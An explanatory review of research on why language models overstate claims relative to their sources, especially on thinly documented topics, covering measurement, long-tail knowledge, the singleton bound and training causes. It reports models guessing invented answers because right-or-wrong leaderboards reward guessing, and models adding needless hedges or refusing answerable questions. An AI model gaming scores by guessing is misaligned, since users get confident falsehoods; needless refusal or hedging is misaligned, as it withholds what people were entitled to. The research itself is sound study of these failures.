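# Overstated claims by language models on obscure topics: causes, measurement and test design

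## What counts as an overstated claim

An overstated claim has some support in its source but is stronger than the source justifies. The source here is the document that an evaluator compares the claim with. For example, a language model overstates a finding when a researcher reports it as tentative and the model restates it as settled. A statement with no basis at all is a different kind of mistake. Overstatement does the most damage on obscure topics, meaning subjects on which few texts exist, because readers have little else to check a claim against.

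Overstatement comes in degrees. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for scoring exaggeration in machine-learning papers, describes overstated claims as rarely false outright. Its scale runs from 0 to 1. A claim is well-stated if the paper's methods and results fully support it, partially overstated if some parts are supported but others go beyond the evidence, and overstated if the evidence does not justify it. A checker that returns only "true" or "false" cannot record partial overstatement.

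### Answering from memory and from documents

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training text well. The model can't look that text up afterward, although it can sometimes reproduce passages. When a question comes without a document, the model generates a reply from the patterns in its parameters, which researchers call closed-book answering. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, tested this by asking models for a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts, with no other material in the prompt.

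In open-book answering, the model can use documents or web search. Typically, a retrieval program adds relevant passages to the prompt, and the model writes its reply from the combined text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, built such a system for medical questions. One model read summaries of the sections in four clinical guidelines and chose the relevant sections. Fourteen models then each received the same sections, with instructions to attach a word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, treats internal parameters, external search and a supplied document as separate knowledge sources.

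An evaluator can compare the claims in an open-book answer with the supplied passage. A closed-book answer comes with no passage, so the evaluator has to find the document that ought to support the claim. A model given documents can still draw on its memory, and one sentence can mix material from both.

### Four ways a claim can grow

In an invented example, researchers follow 24 beehives on one island through one winter and give some of them a treatment. They report that treated hives "appeared to lose fewer bees". When asked about the treatment, a model writes that it prevents winter losses in honeybees.

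That short sentence is stronger than the report in four ways. The table changes them one at a time where possible.

| What grows | How the claim then reads |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the report) | Treated hives on the island appeared to lose fewer bees that winter. |
| Certainty | Treated hives on the island lost fewer bees that winter. |
| Scope | Treated honeybee colonies appear to lose fewer bees in winter. |
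| Causal force | The treatment appeared to reduce losses in the island's hives that winter. |
| Size or precision | Treated hives on the island appeared to lose hardly any bees that winter. |

Certainty is the easiest of these to see, because it often depends on a single hedge, such as "may" or "appeared to". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define the change in certainty as c(output) − c(source), where c is how certain a text sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive result means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the original. In one of their examples, a radiology report offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, and the model's paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause.

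Counting hedges is a poor way to judge how certain a claim sounds. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021), trained annotators rated scientific findings for how certain they sounded, and the ratings correlated only moderately with the number of hedges (r = 0.55). For example, a sentence that calls for more research into whether a relationship is causal plainly expresses doubt without using any word from the paper's hedge list.

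Scope is the population, place and time to which a claim applies. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three shifts in model summaries: from quantified statements to generic ones, from past tense to present, and from description to advice. The beehive sentence makes the first two; "beekeepers should treat their hives" would add the third. Generic statements are vague because they name no quantity. "Children like sweets" could mean some children, most or all, and "prevents winter losses in honeybees" has the same problem. Peters and Chin-Yee also point out that broad statements are legitimate when the evidence supports them. A general sentence about honeybees would be fair after enough trials in enough climates, but 24 hives are too few to support one.

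*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) grades the causal strength of health claims on seven levels. The lowest two are no statement and an explicit statement of no relation, and the other five, in ascending order, are "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases". "Prevents" belongs at the top level, but the island report only compares two groups of hives. If the beekeepers chose to treat their strongest colonies, those colonies might have wintered better anyway. Random assignment of hives would have justified a more causal verb, so the same wording can be sound for one study design and overstated for another.

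The ladder also shows that the dimensions overlap, since "might increase" is both causal and hedged. Still, there is evidence that they can vary separately. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) examined explanations that models wrote from personal sensing data. A restrictive prompt reduced unsupported causal and diagnostic statements fairly consistently, but it had less effect on how confident the wording was.

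A claim can overstate the size of an effect or state it too precisely. "Fewer" losses could mean that only a handful fewer bees died, while "prevents losses" suggests that few or none did. A model could also supply a figure that the researchers never gave, such as a 40% reduction. Pei and Jurgens treat certainty about numbers and certainty about extent as separate aspects of a finding, and they found that doubt about either lowered the overall certainty rating only slightly. A single rating of how confident a text sounds is therefore likely to miss an inflated figure.

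Studies define these categories differently. Zhang and colleagues use strength inflation (such as changing "should" to "must"), scope inflation, causal upgrade and unsupported addition. In one unsupported addition, a model advised low-dose aspirin from week 12 of pregnancy, but the attached quote gave the dose and purpose without a starting date. The added date makes the claim more precise than its quote. If the beehive answer had said that the treatment works by killing mites, that addition would look more like a separate claim. Evaluators need a rule for such cases before scoring.

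### Truth, support, strength and calibration

A careful reader can tell whether the island report supports the model's sentence by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about bees. Whether the treatment prevents winter losses is a separate question, which larger trials could settle regardless of what anyone wrote about the island.

This relation between texts is called groundedness. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test for it, which is whether an ordinary listener would accept the statement "According to P, s", where P is the source passage and s is the claim. The test deliberately leaves out whether s is factual. Suppose the island researchers miscounted, and treated hives lost no fewer bees than the rest. A model that repeats their finding word for word then makes a claim that is grounded but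 false. If the model adds that the island has mild winters, which is true but appears nowhere in the report, the addition is ungrounded.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the difference formally. Under a faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under a factual-correctness criterion, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific detail is untrue. A correct answer with a true extra detail, like the mild winters, therefore fails the first criterion but passes the second. Researchers use "hallucination" for both failures, which obscures the difference. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term, first used for text that its input did not support, came to be used for text that is factually wrong. *HalluLens* (2025)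 argues for separating hallucination from factuality.

Checkers need a separate question about how strongly the evidence supports a claim, because they often accept partial support. In the clinical study, Zhang and colleagues had a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, sort claims into fully supported, partially supported, unsupported and contradicted. Their lenient score accepts full or partial support, while their strict score accepts only full support. The beehive sentence has the right treatment, insects and direction of effect, so it would probably pass the lenient check and fail the strict one. Even if later trials proved the treatment effective everywhere, the sentence would be true but still misrepresent how much the island study had shown. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) point out in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* that a claim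 with many sources can also have support among its citations and still exceed the evidence as a whole.

Calibration is how closely the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right. It is measured over many answers, so it is not a property of a single sentence. If a model attaches 60% confidence to a hundred claims and about sixty are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. One of those claims could still overstate its source, for example by citing the island study as evidence that the treatment prevents winter losses. A model can also preserve every hedge in its sources and still be poorly calibrated, if it reports 95% confidence in answers that are wrong half the time.

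Confident wording may be a poor indicator of accuracy. Abu Ahmad and colleagues found no correlation between how certain the models' paragraphs sounded and how accurate their claims were. Their measure of certainty weakens this result somewhat. They used an automatic estimator by Pei and Jurgens, and Belem and colleagues report that estimators of this type give almost everything a high score. GPT-4o-mini, Perplexity's Sonar and the Llama 2 models all averaged between 4.7 and 4.9 on the estimator's six-point scale, so there was little variation with which to detect a correlation.

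### Why obscurity hides the error

If a model wrote that aspirin prevents all heart attacks, thousands of pages would contradict it and many readers would object without looking anything up. The overstatement in the beehive sentence is harder to catch. The island report may be the only text on the treatment, so a second search would return nothing, or only pages that repeat the report. Nobody has run the larger trial that would correct the finding, and the few people who know the subject may never see the answer. James and colleagues make the related point that weakly supported claims in research papers can persist because independent verification is limited.

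Evaluators face the same shortage. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators first compared each answer with a reference, then consulted outside sources when the reference could not settle a detail. On general-knowledge questions, two annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the island treatment, there may be no outside source, which would leave the truth of the claim open. Evaluators can still check the claim's strength, because they only need to compare the sentence with the report.

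On obscure topics, comparison with the source is therefore usually the more dependable test, but it does not catch the source's own faults. Sumner and colleagues used journal papers as their baseline without assuming the papers were true, and noted that many already contain exaggeration. If the island researchers had overstated their result, a model that copied them would pass the test.

### Needless hedging

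A model can also understate a finding, for example by writing that the island study "may possibly hint at some difference, although nothing can be concluded". A beekeeper who reads this learns less than the researchers found. A caveat such as "the study covered 24 hives on one island" is useful because it states a real limit of the evidence.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the same standard in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. They asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to withstand peer review, then counted the qualifications that the given paragraph did not support. In paragraphs that analysed results, revisions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra contained 1.30 unsupported qualifications per hundred words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Claude and DeepSeek models added few or none under the same request, and no model added them when asked only to polish.

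Astra was right to weaken some of the claims. Two doctoral students checked its rewrites against the full papers and found that the authors had overstated most of the claims Astra retracted outright. But most of the added qualifications they checked were redundant. In a small reader study, people found the rewrites harder to read and thought the authors were less certain. A test that penalises only inflated claims would reward this style and give full marks to the beekeeper's useless answer.

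## Why models guess about thinly documented subjects

Language models answer questions about obscure subjects less accurately than questions about famous ones. When a model lacks the answer, it often gives a wrong one instead of replying that it doesn't know. Rarity in the training text explains why the right answer is missing or hard to retrieve, but not why the model guesses when it could decline to answer. Guessing depends more on what developers train models to do and how they grade the results.

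### Accuracy and the number of training documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that could have taught a model each answer. They took factual questions from two public sets and identified the main entity in each question and in its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They then used a program to search the models' training text for documents that mention both entities, which they called relevant documents.

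Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. This count is only a rough measure, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

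Questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder, since human annotators who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had few, because the first model already answered those badly. The experiment suggests that the documents cause much of the difference in accuracy.

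Mallen, Asai and colleagues independently reached a similar result in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They used an entity's popularity on Wikipedia as a substitute for its frequency in training text, which developers rarely publish. Their question set, PopQA, is still widely used. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe it in *RPDR* (2026) as about 14,300 questions covering 16 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, with answers from the Wikidata database. Each question needs only one fact, so a wrong answer can't come from a mistake in a long chain of reasoning.

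Small models still do poorly on PopQA. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered 32% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 75% for TriviaQA, a general trivia set. Qwen3-8B answered 21% and 64% correctly. The two sets differ in more than the popularity of their subjects, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

Fan and colleagues also checked 700 sentences from model answers by hand and counted how often each sentence's subject and object appeared near each other in Wikipedia. Only 24% of sentences were correct when the count was zero, compared with 81% when it was 20 or more. This resembles the Dante result, but here the pairs came from the models' own sentences, not the correct answers. If a model writes that Dante was born in a town he never visited, the count may be zero because the claim is false. The audit therefore shows that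 low counts help to find errors, but it is weaker evidence that rarity causes them.

### Missing facts and facts the model fails to recall

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. They extended BLOOM's accuracy trend on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match human accuracy.

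In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models lack rare facts or have stored them but cannot recall them. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the text leading up to a fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if, out of eight attempts, most of the model's gradable answers on either task were correct.

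The recall test was stricter and omitted the leading text. The model had to answer four questions about the fact correctly in most attempts. Two followed the order of the original text, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The researchers ran the test with and without "thinking", the intermediate text a model generates before its answer.

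GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Even so, frontier models failed to recall 26–34% of facts without thinking and 11–12% with it. Gemini-3-Pro's results show where popularity matters. The recall columns include only facts the model had stored, and the last column gives the reported gain from thinking.

| Wikipedia pages | Facts stored | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with thinking |
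|---|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Least-viewed fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

Increasing model size seems to have largely solved the problem of storing facts like these, but the gap in accuracy remains. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Many of the larger model's remaining errors came from failing to recall facts it had stored.

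The definitions account for part of the difference between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeds on all four questions. The same rules apply to popular and rare facts, but requiring four successes will magnify a modest difference between them. The effect of thinking is better evidence that models store these facts. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly, but only 5–20% of facts that they had not stored.

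The study also covers only facts in Wikipedia. Even the subjects of its least-read pages are better documented than many others, and developers probably include Wikipedia in their training text. The single report on the island beehives, for example, may not be in a model's training text, in which case the model would have nothing to recall.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews several explanations for how training loses rare facts. Each training passage shifts the model's parameters slightly. A common fact produces many shifts in the same direction, while a rare one produces few, and later text can overwrite them. The model can also reduce its average prediction error by predicting a typical continuation instead of a rare correct one. In the paper's example, a model might predict that someone born in 18th-century France was a peasant, because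 that is more likely than any particular life. Similarly, a model that retained little of the island report might describe what bee treatments usually do.

A model can also lose a fact while writing its answer. Many systems discard unlikely words before choosing the next one, and Badhe and colleagues note that the correct word for a rare fact may be among those discarded.

*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that searches a model's own training data and puts a relevant document into the prompt, which substantially improved answers to questions with few matching training documents. The information was therefore in the training data, even though the model had not answered reliably from memory. This result alone doesn't show whether the model failed to store the information or failed to recall it.

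### The singleton bound

Some errors would remain even if a model stored and recalled everything it had read. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue this mathematically for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a general rule. One of their examples is that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write such sentences, so a good predictor of text should treat them as likely, but one that a model makes up will almost certainly be false.

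A singleton fact is an arbitrary fact that appears exactly once in the training data. The share of singletons gives an estimate of how much the data leaves out. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. About one in five further sightings will probably be of a new species. This method, called the Good-Turing estimate, also works for facts. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are singletons, about 20% of new birthday statements from the same source should concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data.

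The errors come from facts that don't appear in the training text. Singletons help to estimate how many such facts there are, but the model won't necessarily get the singletons wrong, since it may have memorised every one. A model that closely imitates its training text will write about unseen people roughly as often as the source does, but it has no information about their birthdays.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can abstain. Their lower bound on the error rate is:

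error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the singleton rate, the number of singletons divided by N. The smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question is m, which for birthdays is 364 if we ignore leap years. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, it compares how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the training distribution. The bound holds with at least 99% probability over the random choice of facts and training examples.

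Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays and 20 million are singletons, so s is 20%. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%. If the model is perfectly calibrated, δ is zero and the lower bound on the error rate is about 18%. With only one million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term rises to almost 12% and the bound falls to about 8%. The simpler statement that 20% singletons imply at least 20% errors is an approximation for very large datasets.

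The proof relates generating an answer to judging whether an answer is valid. For birthdays, half the statements in the test are true ones from the training distribution and half are random wrong ones. We use the language model as a checker, and accept a statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. For an unseen person, nothing in the training data favours any date. If the model spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365, so the checker rejects even the true one. Unseen people account for 20% of the true statements and therefore 10% of the whole test, so the checker is wrong 10% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate in generation is at least about twice the checker's, apart from the correction terms. Here that gives at least about 20%, which matches the share of true statements that concern unseen people.

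They also show that the bound is close to the best possible. In the birthday case, a calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20.1% with high probability.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, and singletons' share of distinct facts can be very different. In the birthday case, suppose the other 80 million examples cover two million well-known people, with 40 mentions each. Singletons would then make up about 91% of the people but only 20% of the examples. The error rate also depends on users asking about people in the same proportions as the training data, so the 20% figure doesn't predict the result of a test that covers only obscure people.

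### Abstention and objections to the bound

Abstention affects the bound in two ways. First, the definition of a singleton excludes training examples in which the reply is "I don't know", although these still count towards N. If half of the 20 million singletons had been such replies instead, s would fall to 10% and the bound to about 8%. Second, a model can reply "I don't know" more often than that reply appears in its training data. A model that always gives this reply makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model's behaviour no longer matches the training data, which makes δ large and lowers the bound to zero or below.

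The bound therefore applies most directly to base models, which are trained only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate, because a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and otherwise abstain. They also reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. For a released chatbot, the singleton rate alone does not set a minimum error rate.

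Kalai and Vempala name kinds of error that their argument doesn't explain. Models have often invented academic references, but most real references appear several times online, for example in authors' CVs and publication indexes. Few would be singletons, so the argument doesn't imply that a model must invent them. It also doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn. The original theorem also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

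The findings of Calderon and colleagues further limit where the bound applies in practice. If frontier models have stored most of Wikipedia's rare facts, their errors on those facts are largely failures of recall, which the bound doesn't cover. The bound is still relevant to subjects with so few documents that the training data probably missed many of the facts.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The theory assumes that training data contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. The paper argues that errors in real data would raise the error rate, so the first assumption makes its bound conservative. The theory also classifies every answer as valid or invalid, with no category for partly supported answers, which is a more serious limitation for studying overstatement.

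### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Training models to abstain when they lack the answer could prevent these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage abstaining. Most give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Guessing a birthday at random adds little to a model's expected score, since the chance of being right is 1 in 365. Guessing adds more when a model can narrow the possibilities. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and two models can each answer 800 correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the other 200 and scores 80%. The second narrows each to four equally likely answers and picks one. On average, it gains 50 correct answers and scores 85%, but also gives 150 wrong answers. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy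 would rank the second model higher.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but they suspect that its instructions could still lead graders to score "I don't know" below a fairly good answer containing invented details. They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't change developers' incentives while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

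Some training methods create the same incentive. Fan and colleagues trained models with a reward that penalized wrong answers, refusals and empty answers equally. They also tested KnowRL, a method that encourages models to abstain when they lack knowledge. Longer KnowRL training made Qwen3-4B refuse more often without making it more accurate, and the refusals earned no credit. With KnowRL, its accuracy averaged 20.8% across five question sets, compared with 28.6% for the unmodified model. A user would need to know whether the refusals prevented wrong answers, which those scores don't measure.

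This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how much of a model's guessing the incentive causes. Some training also discourages guessing. Badhe and colleagues describe how training on human preferences can teach a model to hedge or refuse obscure questions to avoid being wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several forms of later training have reduced hallucination. How often a particular model guesses will depend on the balance between these pressures, so evaluators need to measure it.

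Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A model can use it to find facts that were missing from its training data or that it didn't retain, but on an obscure subject the search may return nothing useful. If the grader gives zero for "I don't know", guessing is still the model's best strategy for a high score.

### How a familiar name can lead to a guess

To abstain selectively, a model needs some way to separate questions it can answer from those it can't. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing text, contain information about whether an answer is likely to be accurate. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues identified a more specific signal, patterns of activation that indicate whether a model recognises a person, film or other entity. By strengthening these patterns, they could make a model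 refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it didn't.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the cases the researchers traced, the model declined to answer by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppressed that default. This works badly when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he had not written. The researchers suggest that his familiar name suppressed the refusal.

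A model's familiarity with a subject is a poor guide to whether it can answer a particular question about that subject. Kandpal and colleagues also counted every training document that mentioned the entity in the question, whether or not it mentioned the answer. Among questions for which fewer than five documents contained both the entity and the answer, this broader count no longer correlated with accuracy. Training data may mention a town thousands of times but name its first librarian only once. If the town's familiarity makes the model less likely to decline a question about the librarian, the model will answer with little information to support it.

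*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models with invented names that sound familiar. Jung and Gonen combined parts of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of over two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Any description of such a thing is made up. Six open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant.

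The models could therefore often identify a made-up name when the question raised that possibility, yet describe it when the question assumed it was real. The wording of the question clearly matters, because the names came from the same collection in both cases. Jung and Gonen measured only the answers, so their results don't show whether the features found by Anthropic and Ferrando's team were responsible.

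The six models also differed widely. Gemma 3 failed to abstain 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 only 7.3%. But the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a model can invent less partly because it refuses more often in general.

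## Why models state a claim more strongly than its source

A model can overstate a claim even when it has the right fact or document. Researchers have suggested causes at every stage, from the training text to the pages a model reads just before it answers, and several could contribute at the same time.

To show that one of these causes matters, an experiment must change that cause alone and then compare the model's claims with their sources. Few studies do both. Some show that a proposed cause exists without testing its effect on a model, and others measure errors or confident wording instead of claim strength.

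### Training text that is already inflated

Language models learn from press releases, news stories and blogs as well as research papers, and the claims in these secondary texts are often stronger than those in the research they describe. Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued on health-related research in 2011, together with the journal papers and 668 news stories. They checked whether the press releases and news stories contained more direct advice than the papers, stronger causal claims, or stronger conclusions about people based on research in animals, cells or simulations.

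| Type of exaggeration | Press releases | News, if the press release exaggerated | News, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For causal claims, 81% of news stories were exaggerated when the press release was exaggerated, compared with 18% when it was not, so the odds were about 20 times higher. The study was observational, so it can't prove that journalists copied the press releases. A striking finding might lead press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently.

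By these figures, most press releases also made no stronger claims than their papers. Exaggeration didn't clearly bring more coverage. Among press releases on correlational research, 57% of those with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The exaggerated version of a finding therefore may not appear in many more copies than the careful one. The amount of exaggeration may also depend on when a text was written, since *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a later decline.

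Claims can also become firmer as researchers cite one another. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscles produce β amyloid and are injured by it. β amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. He mapped the 675 citations between the 242 English-language papers on the belief in PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

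Those citations formed 220,553 paths supporting the belief, where a path is a chain of papers in which each cites the next. Paths can outnumber citations. If ten papers each cite the same ten reviews, and each review cites the same ten experiments, 200 citations produce 1,000 two-step paths. A belief can therefore appear to have far more support than the data provide.

Greenberg found that, in this network, researchers tended not to cite papers that refuted or weakened the belief, and many papers repeated it without presenting any data on it. Some papers turned a hypothesis into a fact simply by citing it, which is the kind of increase in certainty that evaluators look for in models.

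Other fields show similar problems. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reviews surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, and describes a network built from 51 follow-up studies of the operation. It reports the same distortions that Greenberg found, and reports that a paper questioning whether the surgery works received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces two sets of claims about irrigation, one through 764 documents and the other through 2,926. It checks how many citation chains end in a document that either doesn't make the claim or makes it without citing anything.

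On an obscure topic, the sources that repeat an overstated claim may never correct it. Suppose a press office announces that the island treatment "protects bees from winter losses", and two beekeeping websites copy the sentence. A model's training text may then contain one cautious report and three firm statements. Even if someone repeated the island study, the websites might not mention the new result, just as surgeons largely ignored the critical paper on lung operations.

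A model may also never have seen the cautious text, because publishers often put full papers behind paywalls and leave only the abstract open. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, asked whether abstracts make stronger claims than the papers they summarise. He gave about 34,000 full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open model, which rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each article's abstract, discussion and conclusion claimed the main result.

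In six of the eight journals, claims were weakest in the discussion. They were strongest in the abstract in some journals and in the conclusion in others. Claim strength differed little between sections in the humanities and social science journals. MDPI published all eight journals, and only about 14,000 of the articles had scores for all three sections, partly because some articles lacked a section.

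Thelwall didn't compare the ratings with human judgements, arguing that this is unnecessary because the question is how a language model would interpret the text. But the model rated all three sections in one reply with the whole article in view, so the study doesn't show how it would interpret an abstract alone. The study also didn't test what a model writes after reading an abstract.

These studies show that inflated text is common in some fields, but none of them connects it to a model's output, so its influence on models is a reasonable guess. A direct test would train two models on the same data, except that for one model the press releases and news stories would be rewritten to match the original papers. If that model made weaker claims about the same findings, the inflated text would be a cause. Kandpal and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a fairly small model, retraining it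 without certain documents to test their effect on accuracy.

### Preference training and decisive answers

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

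Training on raters' preferences could teach a model to drop hedges. Suppose one answer is that the island treatment prevents winter losses, and another is that treated hives appeared to lose fewer bees in one small study. A rater who has never seen the report can't tell which answer represents it accurately and may choose the first because it sounds more useful. If many raters do this, the reward model learns to score hedged answers lower. The language model then learns to omit hedges, including those needed to match the source. The risk is probably greater on obscure topics, where few raters can check the answer.

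Zhou and colleagues tested parts of this explanation in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) by comparing how base models, models trained to follow instructions and models trained with RLHF answered questions. As Belem and colleagues summarise the results, a preference for phrases that express certainty emerged after RLHF. Reward models and the human preference data also penalised expressions of uncertainty.

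*Relying on the Unreliable* also reports how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 64% that began "I believe it's" and 4% that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Most of the percentages reported for these and other phrases are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The large gap between certain and doubtful phrases shows that wording affects whether people rely on an answer. It doesn't show which answer they would prefer as raters, and RLHF depends on those preferences.

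This evidence also concerns only a model's confidence in its own answers, as in "I am certain it's Florence". A model could learn to sound that sure and still preserve the hedges in a document it summarises. Belem and colleagues list preference training as one possible reason why models raise certainty when they rewrite text, but note that the earlier work didn't study rewriting and so doesn't establish the cause.

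The findings also date from January 2024, and newer models don't all favour decisive wording. In Belem and colleagues' rewriting tests, Llama 3.3 weakened medical statements more often than it strengthened them. GPT-6 Astra added unsupported qualifications when Liao and colleagues asked it to prepare paragraphs for peer review. If preference training encourages confident wording, other parts of training or different instructions to raters can apparently counteract that effect.

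Researchers could test the explanation by taking a model from just before and just after preference training, asking both versions to restate the same hedged passages, and counting how often each raises the certainty. Some developers release both versions of their open models, so outside researchers could run this test. Researchers could also change the reward to penalise shifts in certainty. If overstatements then became rarer, that would be stronger evidence than any comparison between unrelated models.

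### What a citation does to an answer

A citation might make a model treat a claim as better established than it is. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) compared the error rates of seven models on 110,282 true and false claims, presented with a real citation, a made-up one or none. The claims came from existing question sets in general knowledge, science, law and medicine.

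The researchers counted an answer as an error if it accepted a false claim or denied a true one. If citations made models more trusting, errors would rise on false claims and fall on true ones. None of the seven models showed that pattern with made-up citations. The table shows how much the error rate changed, in percentage points, compared with the same type of claim without a citation.

| Model | True claims | False claims |
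|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 | No clear change |

In the Llama, GPT and Claude models, adding a made-up citation reduced errors on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 points but increased errors on true ones. These models seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with a citation. The Gemma and Phi models made more errors on both true and false claims, with errors on false claims rising by up to 4.6 points. A model that is more likely to reject cited claims would tend to restate them more weakly, so the Llama, GPT and Claude results count somewhat against the idea that citations cause overstatement.

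Some of the denials may also have been reasonable. If a prompt attributes a true general-knowledge fact to an unrelated law journal, there is good reason to object to the citation. The judge model could return only "hallucination" or "not hallucination", and it might have marked such an objection as a denial of the fact. It received the correct label for each claim but couldn't check whether a source existed. Two researchers also annotated 1,500 outputs, with a reported kappa of 0.83, but this seems to measure their agreement with each other rather than with the judge.

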